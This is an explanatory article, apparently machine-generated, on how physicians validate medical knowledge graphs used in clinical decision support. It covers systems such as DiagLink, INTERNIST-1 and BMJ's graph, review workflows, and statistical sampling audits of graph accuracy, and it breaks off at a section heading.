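# Physician validation of medical knowledge graphs used in clinical decision support

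## Medical knowledge graphs and the points at which physicians check them

A medical knowledge graph stores medical facts as a network. Its nodes stand for concepts, such as diseases, symptoms and drugs, and its links stand for the relations between them, such as "causes" or "treats". Developers use these graphs in clinical decision support, software that gives clinicians alerts, diagnoses or recommendations about a particular patient. *Semantic Reasoning in Medicine*, a survey of the field by Sherafatmandjoo, Akbari and Rahmati (2026), describes two traditional families of such software. One applies rules that experts wrote by hand, the other finds patterns in past patient data, and both now use knowledge graphs.

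A wrong fact in a graph can affect many patients because the software uses that fact in every case where it applies. Developers therefore ask physicians to check the graph during construction, approve later changes, and judge the software's suggestions. The errors each check can catch depend on how the software gets from stored facts to a diagnosis.

### A small example graph

A knowledge graph is made of triples, each of which is one fact consisting of two concepts and the relation between them. Six triples are enough for a working example involving metformin, a common diabetes drug, and Addison's disease, a failure of the adrenal glands.

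- metformin, treats, type 2 diabetes
- metformin, has side effect, loss of appetite
- metformin, has side effect, metallic taste
- type 2 diabetes, causes, fatigue
- Addison's disease, causes, fatigue
- Addison's disease, causes, loss of appetite

All six triples are true. Because they share concepts, they join into paths. One path runs from type 2 diabetes through metformin to metallic taste, although no single triple connects the disease with that symptom.

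Triples can be linked only if the same thing has the same name in each. A terminology is a standard list of coded medical concepts that sets these names. SNOMED CT covers clinical concepts in general, and RxNorm covers drugs. *An open access medical knowledge base for community driven diagnostic decision support* (2019) describes a collection of more than 2,000 diseases and nearly 450 drugs that takes its disease names from ICD-10, the international classification of diseases, and its drug names from RxNorm. A graph can miss facts when names vary. In *Learning a Health Knowledge Graph from Electronic Medical Records*, Rotmensch, Halpern and colleagues (2017) searched emergency department notes for symptoms and dropped any with fewer than ten mentions. The bull's-eye rash of Lyme disease fell below this threshold because staff wrote it in so many ways ("bullseye", "bull eye" and so on).

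The six triples don't include their provenance, the record of where a triple came from, who approved it and when. *A Knowledge Graph–Enhanced Question-Answering System for Chinese Patent Medicines in Pediatric Influenza* (2026) describes a plan to store each fact with its source publication, the period for which it is valid, its current status and a pointer to any fact that replaced it. Editors would mark outdated facts as inactive instead of deleting them, so that they could trace or reverse changes. Sherafatmandjoo and colleagues list better provenance tracking among the field's unmet needs.

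### From symptoms to a ranked list of diseases

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *DIAGLINK*, describe a diagnostic assistant, DiagLink, with an unusually simple scoring rule. A large language model (LLM), an AI model trained on text, first reads the patient's history and picks out the symptoms. The software matches each symptom to the most similar node in the graph and drops the symptom if no node is similar enough. Every disease one link away from a matched symptom becomes a candidate. The distance between a disease and a symptom is the number of links on the shortest path between them, and each candidate's score is a sum over all the matched symptoms:

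score(disease) = Σ 1 / distance(disease, symptom)

A symptom that no path reaches adds zero.

Suppose a patient reports fatigue, loss of appetite and a metallic taste. Both diseases in the small graph are candidates because each is linked directly to fatigue. The first two rows below give their scores.

| Disease | Fatigue | Loss of appetite | Metallic taste | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type 2 diabetes | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 + 1/2 + 1/2 = 2.0 |
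| Addison's disease | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 + 1 + 1/3 = 2.33 |
| Type 2 diabetes, after one false link | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 + 1 + 1/2 = 2.5 |

Addison's disease ranks first. Suppose a program that extracts facts from articles processes a sentence about diabetic patients who lost their appetite on metformin, and wrongly attributes the drug's side effect to diabetes. The graph gains a false seventh triple, "type 2 diabetes, causes, loss of appetite". This shortens one distance from 2 to 1, so type 2 diabetes rises to 2.5 and the ranking reverses.

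The rule counts links regardless of what they mean. Addison's disease gets its last third of a point from a path that runs from loss of appetite to metformin to metallic taste, which has nothing to do with the adrenal glands. Direct links between a disease and a symptom also add the most to the score, so a false link attached directly to a disease distorts it most. Shortening a path from two links to one adds half a point, while shortening it from three to two adds a sixth.

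DiagLink then merges the graph's three highest-scoring diseases with a list the LLM generates from its training. It gives the LLM the graph's information on each disease, including the shortest paths to the patient's symptoms. The LLM rates each disease from 0 to 10, and DiagLink shows the physician the top three. A false link in the graph can therefore put a disease on the list and then be given to the LLM as evidence for it.

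### Graph facts in a language model's prompt

The last step in DiagLink is retrieval-augmented generation, in which software retrieves facts or documents and gives them to a language model to use in its answer. *Leveraging Medical Knowledge Graphs Into Large Language Models for Diagnosis Prediction* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows the method in more detail through a system called DR.KNOWS. Its graph comes from the Unified Medical Language System, a US National Library of Medicine resource with about 4.5 million concepts and 15 million relations. From the resource's 270 types of relation, one physician chose the 107 most useful for diagnosis, keeping "causative agent of", for example, and dropping "inverse isa", which only places one concept under another. This selection did not involve checking individual triples.

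DR.KNOWS first extracts the medical concepts from a hospital progress note and collects each concept's neighbours in the graph. A trained ranking model scores each path by its relevance to the note, keeps the best few, and extends those by one more link. The software then writes the remaining paths into the prompt as chains of concept, relation and concept, along with the note and an instruction to give the top three diagnoses with reasons.

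Gao and colleagues tested the system with T5 and GPT-3.5-Turbo. With five worked examples in the prompt, adding the paths raised GPT-3.5's F-score for naming the right diagnostic concepts from about 21 to 26 out of 100. The F-score combines the share of the model's diagnoses that were right with the share of the right diagnoses it found. Two medical professionals read the model's reasoning on 92 notes and agreed with it in 51 cases with the paths and 46 without. The model left out diagnoses in 15 cases with the paths and 9 without, a difference that chance could explain. Both models are several generations old, so the scores don't show how well current systems would do.

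In one case with errors, the software retrieved a path from "drug allergy" to an allergy to a particular antihistamine, although the patient's note recorded no known drug allergies. The same prompt also contained a path to cirrhosis of the liver, the correct diagnosis, but the model left it out of its answer.

### Who supplied the facts

For decades physicians supplied the facts by hand. The best-documented case is INTERNIST-1, a diagnostic program for internal medicine that the physician Jack Myers and the computer scientist Harry Pople began at the University of Pittsburgh in the early 1970s. It stored a profile of each disease, listing the findings that can occur in it, along with links between diseases. *A History of the INTERNIST-1 and Quick Medical Reference (QMR) Computer-Assisted Diagnosis* (Miller, 2010) describes how the team made the profiles. A contributor, often a senior medical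 student or a resident, spent two to four weeks reading 50 to 250 articles on a single disease. The profile included a finding only if two separate groups had reported it from patients they had observed themselves. The contributor took inconsistencies to specialists, and Myers then led a seminar to compare the draft with the profiles of similar diseases.

Each entry recorded a link and judgements of its strength. Miller, Pople and Myers (1982), in *INTERNIST-1, An Experimental Computer-Based Diagnostic Consultant for General Internal Medicine*, set out the scoring. A finding that occurs in only one disease added 80 points to that disease's score. If the patient lacked a finding that essentially every case of the disease has, the disease lost 30 points. If the patient had a finding that needed explaining and the disease's profile did not contain it, the disease lost 40. DiagLink's rule has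 no such deductions, so a missing link only forfeits part of a point. In INTERNIST-1, a finding missing from the profile counted against the right diagnosis, and Myers, in *The background of INTERNIST I and QMR*, called such omissions "particularly troublesome".

In the 1980s Miller and Myers moved the knowledge base to personal computers as Quick Medical Reference (QMR), a set of tools that clinicians could consult in seconds or minutes. A full INTERNIST-1 analysis had taken 60 to 90 minutes. An editing program for QMR later recorded what would now be called provenance: the sources behind each entry, a rating from 1 to 5 of how well each source supported it, and case counts such as 15 of 31 patients. Building the knowledge base was slow. It had taken 15 person-years by 1982, when it held just over 500 diseases and, by the team's estimate, 70 to 75% of the major diagnoses in internal medicine.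 Miller puts the total by 2010 at about 50 person-years.

Rotmensch and colleagues tried to avoid that labour by learning the links between 156 diseases and 491 symptoms from the records of 273,174 emergency visits to one Boston hospital. Their best model, called noisy OR, treats each disease as a cause that sometimes fails to produce its symptom. If f is the probability that a given disease fails to produce the symptom, and l is the probability that the symptom appears with none of the listed diseases present, then the chance of seeing the symptom is 1 − (1 − l) × (the product of f over all the diseases the patient has). The strength of a link is 1 − f, which was 0.401 for appendicitis and nausea. Because the model considers all of a patient's diseases together, it partly avoids an error made by two simpler models, which linked bone loss to shingles because both are common in old age. It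 still produced some odd weak links, such as those from bed bug bites to sadness (0.026) and hallucination (0.009).

Physicians then rated the proposed links in random order, without knowing which method had produced them. They judged whether the disease causes the symptom always, sometimes, rarely or never. At a cut-off that captured 60% of the correct links, 85% of the links above it were correct. Rotmensch and colleagues proposed that a clinician could then remove the incorrect links, fewer than 2 in 10, leaving a graph with no false links. This assumes the clinician spots every wrong link. The standard was also generous, since a link counted as correct even if the disease "rarely" causes the symptom. Only one physician rated the full set, and a second rated 15 diseases for comparison.

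Language models can now do the extraction and even write the source text. In DiagLink, an LLM drafts disease descriptions, an expert corrects them, and an LLM then extracts triples from the corrected text with a separate prompt. For *Reframing AI for Rare Disease Recognition* (2026), two experts rated LLM-written profiles of four diseases and reports from a rare disease organisation for accuracy, completeness, usefulness and specificity, without knowing which were which. These experts start from a finished draft, whereas Myers's contributors read the literature and wrote the facts down themselves.

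### Three points of checking

Physicians can check a knowledge graph when a team first builds it, and again whenever someone adds, alters or removes a triple. Both are graph validation, which means checking whether the facts in the graph are correct, current and safe to use. Physicians can also judge a single AI suggestion about a patient, which is clinician oversight. *The iOSC3 System* (2013), on software for supervising cardiac patients, makes a related distinction between technical evaluation, which covers the stored knowledge and the quality of the solutions, and evaluation of the system as people use it.

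Initial approval covers only the triples that existed at the time. In the small example, a physician could have correctly approved all six original triples, and the seventh would still have reversed the ranking. Reviewing a new triple by itself also doesn't check the old ones around it. Even a true addition can do harm if editors add detail to one disease and neglect competing diagnoses, because the more detailed disease then matches more symptoms. To guard against this, when a new profile introduced a new finding, Miller's team asked whether the finding belonged in other profiles too. Every two to three years, they also reran a stored set of classic cases to see whether changes since the last run had made any of the diagnoses worse.

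A correct graph can still yield a wrong suggestion. If the patient with fatigue, loss of appetite and a metallic taste has type 2 diabetes and takes metformin, the drug probably explains two of the three complaints. The rule still ranks Addison's disease first, even though all six original triples are true. INTERNIST-1 made similar errors in practice. Miller and colleagues tested it on 19 difficult published cases, and it missed 18 of the 43 major diagnoses. They sorted its errors into faults in the knowledge base and faults in the program. The most frequent error, with six instances, was a program fault in which a finding was attributed to the wrong diagnosis. In one case, the program attributed a patient's low potassium to hepatic encephalopathy, a brain disorder that follows liver failure. The two do occur together, but low potassium contributes to the disorder. The program treated the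 low potassium as explained and did not search for its cause.

A false triple can also lead the software to the right diagnosis, which makes the error harder to notice. Once the false triple is in the graph, the software puts type 2 diabetes first for the patient on metformin. The patient does have type 2 diabetes, so the physician has no reason to object, and the false triple stays. A second patient, who has Addison's disease, then arrives with only fatigue and loss of appetite. Without the false triple, Addison's disease would score 2.0 and type 2 diabetes 1.5, but with it they are tied. *Improving rare disease classification using imperfect knowledge graph* (2019) found that a graph with gaps and errors still helped software classify rare diseases. High overall accuracy is therefore weak evidence that any particular triple is correct.

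Clinician oversight is vulnerable to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should prompt doubt. A physician who does reject a wrong suggestion protects one patient, but the graph stays unchanged unless someone traces the error to its source. Whenever INTERNIST-1 misdiagnosed a case with a confirmed diagnosis, Myers performed what Miller calls an "autopsy on the system", searching the knowledge base for the gap responsible. He changed the entry only if the published literature supported the correction.

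## How physicians review and update a graph: published system designs

Since INTERNIST-1, many teams have had a language model do most of the writing and physicians check it. Zhou and colleagues describe this process for DiagLink in enough detail to trace a single correction through the software and see where it could be lost.

DiagLink starts with a full graph, PrimeKG, which is public and covers about 17,000 diseases. It has about 130,000 concepts and 4 million links drawn from curated databases. Zhou and colleagues describe no review of the whole graph before use. The software prompts for review one disease at a time, as diseases come up in patients' cases.

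### How a disease gets onto DiagLink's worklist

For each patient, DiagLink combines up to three diseases from the graph with up to three from the LLM. It then looks up each disease's subgraph, meaning the disease and the facts attached to it. Any one of three conditions puts the disease on a worklist for experts:

- The graph does not contain the disease.
- No earlier case has used the disease's subgraph.
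- Too much time has passed since an expert last reviewed the disease. The limit is adjustable, and Zhou and colleagues give no value for it.

The experts have the most work at the start, when nearly every disease is new to the system. Zhou and colleagues expect the workload to fall until experts act as occasional supervisors. But a case brings up six diseases at most, so covering all 17,000 would take more than 2,800 cases even if no disease came up twice. Common diseases will come up repeatedly, and a rare one may not be reviewed until a patient seems to have it.

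That review may also come too late for the patient. Zhou and colleagues say that every candidate disease has a node at the ranking step because the expert process adds missing ones, which implies that the graph is updated before the ranking. But they describe the experts' work as an update that follows a diagnostic session and benefits later ones. If the update comes after the ranking, the patient whose case exposed the gap gets a ranking based on unreviewed facts.

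None of the three conditions is triggered by new evidence. Suppose a hospital sets the time limit at 12 months, an expert reviews a disease in January, and a regulator withdraws one of the disease's drugs in February. Judging from the published conditions, DiagLink could keep retrieving the old triple until the following January, and even then the review would wait until the disease next became a candidate for some patient. The system's design goals include adding updated treatment guidelines, and experts can choose which parts of the graph to revise, so an expert who had heard of the withdrawal could presumably make the change. But Zhou and colleagues describe no feed of guidelines, drug alerts or journal articles that would inform the expert. One of the two clinical experts they interviewed recommended connecting the updates more closely to existing sources of medical knowledge.

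A physician's rejection of a suggestion isn't on the list either. DiagLink lets physicians revise or reject any diagnosis and records when they do. Their view of the graph also includes an editing box, but Zhou and colleagues don't say whether entries reach the experts. In INTERNIST-1, by contrast, a wrong diagnosis was the reason to search the knowledge base.

### The draft and the expert's edits

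Once a disease is on the worklist, the LLM (GPT-4.1 in the published version) drafts a description of it. The prompt contains the disease's name and, if the graph already has the disease, the concepts directly linked to it. A template requires a definition, the main symptoms, the "red-flag" symptoms that signal danger, the usual course, and the first- and second-line treatments.

The expert corrects factual errors and expands passages that lack detail, for example by adding a rare but dangerous symptom. The expert also adjusts the emphasis on particular symptoms or treatments, keeps a drug's uses separate from its contraindications (conditions in which patients should not take it), and decides when the text is complete.

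Zhou and colleagues don't mention giving the LLM any articles or guidelines for this draft. If it had none, the draft's content would come from the model's training and the graph under review. If the graph contained the false triple from the earlier example, "type 2 diabetes, causes, loss of appetite", the prompt would link the two concepts and the LLM could repeat the error in a fluent paragraph. The expert would have to recognise the error from memory or check the claim elsewhere. The expert who asked for better sources also suggested linking to the literature for points without a clear clinical answer.

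### From approved text to triples

The LLM then extracts triples from the approved text. The expert has so far approved only sentences, but the graph stores triples, so extraction can introduce errors after the approval. For example, a true sentence about losing appetite on metformin could still produce the false triple above.

The software then removes repeats. It drops any new triple that exactly matches an existing one. It also calculates how similar in meaning each new triple is to every existing triple, and removes the new one if

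sim(new triple, existing triple) ≥ ε

where ε is a threshold that the developers choose. Software commonly measures such similarity by converting each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and comparing the lists. Zhou and colleagues use embeddings to match symptoms to nodes, but they don't say how they encode whole triples or what value ε has. The filter is useful when an LLM rewords a known fact, for example by writing "metformin, is used for, type 2 diabetes" when the graph already has "metformin, treats, type 2 diabetes".

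It could also discard a correction. Suppose the graph contains "drug A, indicated for, disease B", and new evidence shows that the drug harms patients with that disease. The expert corrects the text, and the LLM extracts "drug A, contraindicated for, disease B". The two triples differ only in their relations, which are opposites, but opposites often have similar embeddings because people use them in similar contexts. If the similarity reaches ε, the software deletes the correction and keeps the outdated triple. This risk is inferred from the design and depends on the encoding and the threshold. Zhou and colleagues report no test of it.

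After the filter has run, the expert has another chance to catch the problem and can edit the graph directly by deleting triples, changing their relations or adding links. The screen highlights new and changed items and dims older ones. An expert who remembers reversing the drug's status could find the old triple and relabel it, but that triple would be among the dimmed items, and the published description doesn't include any display of the discarded triples. Zhou and colleagues present this stage as a check for both redundancy and consistency, but the two automatic tests only check for repeats, so the expert has to find any contradictions.

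The surviving error would not change which diseases become candidates, because the selection score counts links regardless of what they mean. It could still affect the final ranking, because the LLM rates the candidates using facts from the graph, which Zhou and colleagues say include relations involving medications. The software also retrieves the drugs linked to each leading diagnosis for the LLM to use in writing treatment recommendations, so the error could affect those too.

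Deleting an outdated statement from the draft has a similar weakness. If the expert strikes out an old treatment, the LLM extracts no triple for it. But the merge, as described, adds new triples to the graph, and Zhou and colleagues describe no step that compares the old subgraph with the approved text to find missing facts. The old treatment would therefore stay in the graph until the expert also deleted it there.

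### The merge and its record

When the expert has finished, DiagLink merges the subgraph into the main graph. It saves each change with its provenance and a timestamp, and a separate view shows what changed. Physicians can hover over a fact to see who reviewed it and when, so they can be more careful with one that nobody has reviewed for years.

The date may suggest more checking than took place, because the time limit runs from the last review of the disease as a whole. An expert who adds one symptom would therefore restart the time limit for every old triple attached to that disease, including dimmed ones the expert never examined. Zhou and colleagues don't explain what physicians see for triples from PrimeKG that no one has reviewed. They mention one reviewing expert per update, but no second reader and no rule for experts who disagree.

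Their user study measured consultations and diagnoses but not the effect of graph updates, which they leave to long-term observation in real use. They give no figures for how often experts corrected a draft, how long a review took or how many triples the filter removed.

### Six other divisions of labour

Other teams have given physicians different parts of the work. In *Knowledge graph construction for heart failure using large language models* (2024), Xu, Gu and colleagues had three senior specialists check triples extracted by GPT-3.5, a model now several generations old. In *A self-correcting Agentic Graph RAG for clinical decision support in hepatology* (2025), Hu, Xuan and colleagues used a version of GPT-3.5 to extract facts from 53 guidelines on liver disease, then gave the results to experts. In *TCMRD* (2025), Li, Xia and colleagues built a rheumatology graph from Chinese medical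 books written no later than 1911, labelling the core texts by hand and using GPT-4 for an additional collection of 10,468 prescriptions.

In *From Guidelines to Guarantees* (2025), Lundin, Nakakana and Chabot-Couture had one physician convert a World Health Organization (WHO) handbook on childhood illness into a graph by hand. The medical publisher BMJ Group uses editors and clinical advisers to maintain a commercial graph. Middleton and Walsh describe this graph on the publisher's behalf in *Why the BMJ knowledge graph*. In *Automated Construction of Medical Indicator Knowledge Graphs* (2025), Wang, Shi and colleagues checked only a sample of the triples in a graph of laboratory tests and other clinical measurements.

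| Graph | Who reviews | What they see | How much they review | How they settle disagreement | How an old fact comes out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiagLink | An expert, whose name goes on the record | LLM draft, then the graph with changes highlighted | Diseases that meet a trigger | Not described | The expert deletes or relabels it |
| Heart failure | Three senior specialists | Triples from the LLM or from junior staff | Everything | Two of three decide | Not described |
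| Hepatology | Liver specialists, number not given | Facts already merged across guidelines | Everything | Not described | Experts remove errors before release; nothing described for later |
| Rheumatology | Operators, then clinicians with researchers | AI labels beside the original text, then the graph | Everything the AI labelled | Meeting with outside experts | Reviewers delete or change it during construction; nothing described for later |
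| Child health | One physician | The handbook itself | Everything | No second reviewer | Not described |
| BMJ | Clinical advisers, editors, informatics staff | New studies and guidelines | Topics with new evidence, plus scheduled updates | Not described | Not described for the graph |
| Clinical measurements | Clinical experts, number not given | Extracted triples and a short checklist | A sample | They escalate hard cases; to whom is not given | Not described |

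### The cost of checking everything

A full review can take a lot of specialist time, as it did in the heart failure project. Xu and colleagues divided their source documents into 287 passages of 500 to 700 words. Seven residents and graduate students annotated the passages by hand for comparison with the LLM's annotations. The three specialists (two directors and a deputy director of cardiovascular departments) then corrected both sets and added what was missing.

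Replacing the junior staff with the LLM cut the average total time per passage from 92.6 to 32.1 minutes. All the savings came from the initial annotation, which took people about an hour and the LLM about a minute. The specialists saved no time, spending 30.7 minutes correcting a human annotation and 32.1 minutes correcting the LLM's. At that rate, the 287 passages would take about 154 hours. The finished graph has about 10,700 triples, so each would get less than a minute of review, including reading. Xu and colleagues don't say whether the 32 minutes is one specialist's time or the combined time of all three. They describe no updates, but repeating the full review every year would take roughly the same time again, for a graph centred on one disease.

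Some triples in that graph had no source passage to check, because Xu and colleagues also asked the LLM to propose missing links from its general medical knowledge. To catch invented facts, they asked the model about the same link in several ways, for example whether high blood pressure raises the risk of heart failure, and then which disease high blood pressure makes more likely. However, a model can give the same wrong answer each time. The specialists verified every part of the graph, according to the paper, but it is unclear what they compared these extra links with.

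Reviewing a sample takes less work than reviewing the whole graph. In the project on clinical measurements, experts check selected triples against a short checklist, and the team uses their feedback to improve the prompts and extraction rules. Wang and colleagues report that 212 of 240 reviewed triples were correct. The experts can fix the 28 wrong ones directly, but errors outside the sample remain unless the team runs the extraction again and the improved prompts remove them. The paper's table of example measurements lists the normal range of testosterone as 300 to 1,000 nanograms per litre for men and 200 to 800 for women. The men's range is probably ten times too low, because those figures are the usual ones per decilitre (a tenth of a litre).

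### What the reviewers have in front of them

A specialist who reviews every fact can still miss a conflict if the software merged the evidence first. In the hepatology graph, a link between a disease and a recommended drug has a strength level and a numerical weight that expresses confidence in the recommendation. When several guidelines recommend the same drug for the same disease, the software averages the weights and keeps the strongest level. Hu and colleagues send the facts to the experts only after this step.

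Suppose a 2012 guideline strongly recommends a drug, with a weight of 0.9, and a 2024 guideline recommends it only weakly, with a weight of 0.3. The merged link would have a weight of 0.6 and the level "strong", which comes from the older guideline. The 53 guidelines span 15 years, and Hu and colleagues describe no preference for recent ones. Experts could correct the result if they saw both guidelines, but Hu and colleagues don't make clear whether experts see anything beyond the merged link.

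The experts' changes follow a simple formula:

final set = (LLM's set − items removed) ∪ items added

A reviewer can judge whether to remove an item shown on the screen, but a missing item is hard to notice without the source. In the rheumatology project, operators compare the AI's labels with the text of the source book to check that the triples match it and to find omissions. They then import the results into the database and check that the links are complete. In the third step, clinicians and researchers review the overall structure and then the individual entities and links. The clinicians look for conflicts with professional knowledge of traditional Chinese medicine.

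A triple can be correct as a record of an old book and still conflict with current practice. Li and colleagues allow reviewers to delete or change conflicting items, which could remove an accurate record of what a historical author recommended. Their core material records the source and the dynasty, which gives some protection against misreading. The dynasty matters for doses because units changed over time, so "3 liang" of cinnamon did not always mean the same amount.

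The physician who built the child-health graph worked directly from the WHO handbook, an 80-page set of flowcharts and checklists. Lundin and colleagues had first tried automatic extraction, but the software could not reliably follow colour-coded paths and nested decisions. The physician, who has more than 15 years of clinical practice and has used these guidelines in sub-Saharan Africa, identified the concepts and possible links on each page. The next stages were to encode the links, compare them with the handbook for completeness, and resolve ambiguous cases with explanatory notes.

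Some medical advice doesn't fit into a triple, even when the source is available. For example, the graph links the condition "some dehydration" to the follow-up instruction "follow-up in 2 days if not improving". It stores the qualifier "if not improving" inside a node's name, so a person can read it, but software that only follows links would treat the follow-up as unconditional.

### Votes, meetings and single reviewers

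For the heart failure graph, an answer is accepted if two of the three specialists give it. Xu and colleagues report a Cohen's kappa of 0.85 for the specialists' judgements. Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two raters beyond chance, and 1 is perfect agreement, so 0.85 is high. However, the paper reports a single value for three specialists and does not explain how the team calculated it.

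A vote is quick, but it gives no extra weight to relevant expertise. Two of the three reviewers work in cardiovascular medicine and the third is a surgeon, so the first two could outvote the surgeon on a question about surgery. The rule also gives no result if all three propose different corrections, and Xu and colleagues don't mention a fallback.

The rheumatology team handles disputes by discussion. Its clinicians and researchers correct data-entry mistakes and simple misunderstandings immediately. For harder conflicts, they meet with outside authorities, who consult the classical texts, modern clinical research and expert consensus before deciding whether to delete or modify the item. A minority view can therefore change the outcome if the evidence supports it. Li and colleagues don't report how many disputes reached a meeting, who makes the final decision, or whether the graph stores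 the reasons for it.

Only one physician wrote the child-health graph, so it has no record of disagreement, and Lundin and colleagues acknowledge that they could not measure agreement between reviewers. They argue that the handbook's fixed decision rules leave less room for personal judgement, which is reasonable for most of its content but less so for the ambiguous cases the physician had to resolve. The same physician later reviewed 432 multiple-choice questions that software had generated from the graph. That review could expose faults in the software, but a physician who had misread a flowchart could easily approve a question based on the same misreading. The graph is meant for testing language models, and the team says it is not suitable for clinical decisions. An error in it would therefore distort test scores and could make a model's wrong medical knowledge look right.

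### BMJ's editorial process

BMJ's process starts with new evidence, a trigger that DiagLink lacks. Clinical academics and consultants, most of them in the United States, follow the literature and guidelines and alert BMJ's content team when a finding should change practice. The content team revises the clinical text, and informatics specialists then encode the change in the graph. Middleton and Walsh say the graph covers more than thirty specialties and that each statement links to graded evidence. Their paper promotes a product that BMJ sells and contains no figures on errors or delays.

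They also describe the graph as "updated daily". This presumably means some part of it changes each day, because BMJ's *Our evidence* describes separate update schedules for different topics. Popular topics and those with fast-moving research get more frequent routine updates, and urgent subjects such as Covid-19 have had weekly ones. For high-priority topics, information specialists start by searching for systematic reviews and guidelines.

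More detail is available for BMJ Best Practice, the publisher's text reference for clinicians. Its staff monitor new guidelines, reviews and trials, pharmacists sort incoming drug alerts, and section editors assess user feedback, so a clinician's complaint can start a review. According to BMJ Best Practice's *Our robust evidence process*, a pharmacist or senior editor signs off on accuracy, and outside experts review all new topics. An older, undated BMJ Best Practice page sets targets of 24 to 48 hours for drug withdrawals and other safety changes, and one month for evidence that changes practice.

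Those targets apply to the text. Middleton and Walsh say that BMJ keeps the graph synchronised with its clinical content, but they give no time limit for encoding a change and don't mention a clinician who checks the encoded version against the revised text. As with DiagLink, an encoding error could turn a correct paragraph into a wrong triple.

### Withdrawing a fact

When a source proves unreliable, editors need to know which facts depend on it so they can withdraw them. Staff at BMJ Best Practice routinely check whether journals have retracted any cited references, then assess the affected topics. The evidence links that Middleton and Walsh describe would allow a similar search of the graph, although they don't say that BMJ performs one.

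Merging facts makes them harder to withdraw. In the hepatology example, a team that wanted to remove the 2012 guideline would need the original weights, 0.9 and 0.3, which can't be recovered from the merged value of 0.6 alone. Hu and colleagues don't say whether the graph keeps the original values. They call the graph static and acknowledge that it may lag behind research. They propose software agents that would monitor the literature and suggest changes for experts to approve before the graph is updated.

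In the child-health design, software generates each new set of test questions from the current graph, so deleting an outdated link stops new questions from using it as the correct answer. A person still has to find that link by comparing the new edition of the handbook with the graph, and Lundin and colleagues describe no procedure for doing this.

Under the plan for the paediatric influenza graph, editors mark an outdated fact as inactive and link it to its replacement. None of the seven descriptions includes this arrangement. DiagLink comes closest because it records each saved change, but Zhou and colleagues don't say whether an expert can use that record to restore a deleted triple.

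## Audits of graph accuracy by experts and by software

Experts can review every triple only in a small graph. At the pace of the heart failure specialists, reviewing PrimeKG's 4 million links would take about 30 years of full-time work. Teams with large graphs can instead run an audit, in which experts rate a sample of triples and the team uses the ratings to estimate how many in the whole graph are wrong. Some teams replace the experts with formulas or language models to save labour.

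### Estimating an error rate from a sample

In the simplest audit, every triple in the graph has the same chance of entering the sample. If experts find 45 of 50 triples correct, the estimated accuracy is 90%. A different 50 would probably give a slightly different figure, so auditors report a confidence interval, a range of plausible values around the estimate. A good method for 95% confidence intervals produces a range containing the true accuracy in about 95 of every 100 audits. The textbook method, the Wald interval, is

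p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

where p is the share of correct triples in the sample and n is the number of triples rated. For 45 out of 50, the range runs from 82% to 98%. The formula doesn't include the size of the graph, so the same number of ratings gives about the same precision for a million triples as for a hundred million.

The Wald interval breaks down when nearly every triple in the sample is correct. Marchesin and Silvello (2024), in *Efficient and Reliable Estimation of Knowledge Graph Accuracy*, give the example of a graph that is 90% accurate and an auditor who rates 30 triples and finds no errors. This happens by luck in about 4% of such samples. With p equal to 1, the formula gives a range from 100% to 100%, which suggests certainty. An auditor who planned to stop once the interval was narrow enough would stop there. Marchesin and Silvello recommend the Wilson interval:

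(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

For 30 correct triples out of 30, the Wilson interval runs from 89% to 100% and so includes the true value.

The same caution applies to a sample of 50 with no errors. If a fraction e of the graph's triples is wrong, the chance that 50 random triples are all correct is (1 − e)⁵⁰, which falls to 5% when e is 5.8%. A clean sample of 50 is therefore compatible with an error rate of about 6%, or more than 200,000 wrong triples in a graph the size of PrimeKG. The upper limit of the Wilson interval is slightly higher, at 7%, because the interval allows for error in both directions. The table applies the (1 − e)ⁿ calculation to other sample sizes.

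| Triples rated, all correct | Highest error rate compatible with the result |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The 95% describes how often the method's range would contain the true accuracy over many audits, not the probability that a particular graph's accuracy lies in the range. *Credible Intervals for Knowledge Graph Accuracy Estimation* (2025) proposes a Bayesian alternative that does give that probability, but the auditor must first state how likely each error rate seemed before the audit. An auditor who considered all rates equally likely and then found no errors in 50 triples could conclude that the error rate has a 95% probability of being below 5.7%.

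Klie, Haladjian and colleagues (2024) report in *On Efficient and Statistical Quality Estimation for Data Annotation* that teams checking labelled data mostly choose sample sizes without statistical justification, and usually choose small ones. They suggest acceptance sampling, in which the team sets a pass mark in advance instead of estimating the exact error rate. This can halve the number of ratings needed. For example, a hospital could guard against error rates above 1% by accepting a graph only if 300 random triples contained no errors. However, a graph with an error rate of only 0.5% would still fail 78% of the time. A plan that tolerates a few errors in a larger sample would reject fewer good graphs.

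### Errors that occur in groups

These calculations assume that errors in different triples are independent, but many errors have a common cause. If software reads "MS" as multiple sclerosis in notes where it means mitral stenosis, a heart valve disease, it could attach many wrong facts to multiple sclerosis.

Rating related triples together nevertheless saves time, because an expert who has read about a drug can check a second fact about it faster. Gao, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient Knowledge Graph Accuracy Evaluation*, designed a sampling framework to reduce this labour while preserving the statistical guarantees. In the version that later studies treat as standard, the auditor picks concepts at random, with probability proportional to their number of triples, then rates a few random triples about each, up to a fixed limit. *Efficient and Reliable Estimation of Named Entity Linking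 Quality* (2026), a biomedical case study, explains that the limit stops a concept with thousands of triples from using up the budget. The plain average of the sampled concepts' accuracies is an unbiased estimate because concepts with many triples are already more likely to enter the sample.

The uncertainty now depends on how much accuracy varies from one concept to the next:

variance = Σ (aᵢ − ā)² / (k(k − 1))

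Here aᵢ is the accuracy found for concept i, ā is the average, and k is the number of concepts. Suppose an auditor rates five triples about each of ten drugs and finds all 50 correct. If errors occurred independently in each triple, the 6% limit would still hold. If each error affected every triple about a drug, the auditor would in effect have checked only ten items, and an error rate of 26% would be compatible with the result. The variance formula gives zero in both cases, so Marchesin and Silvello also adapted the Wilson interval to samples drawn in groups.

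Links between facts can also reduce how many facts people have to rate. In *KGEval* (2016), people rate some facts, and software uses rules connecting the facts to infer ratings for others. However, a faulty rule would produce wrong ratings for facts that nobody checked.

### The MedKGent audit

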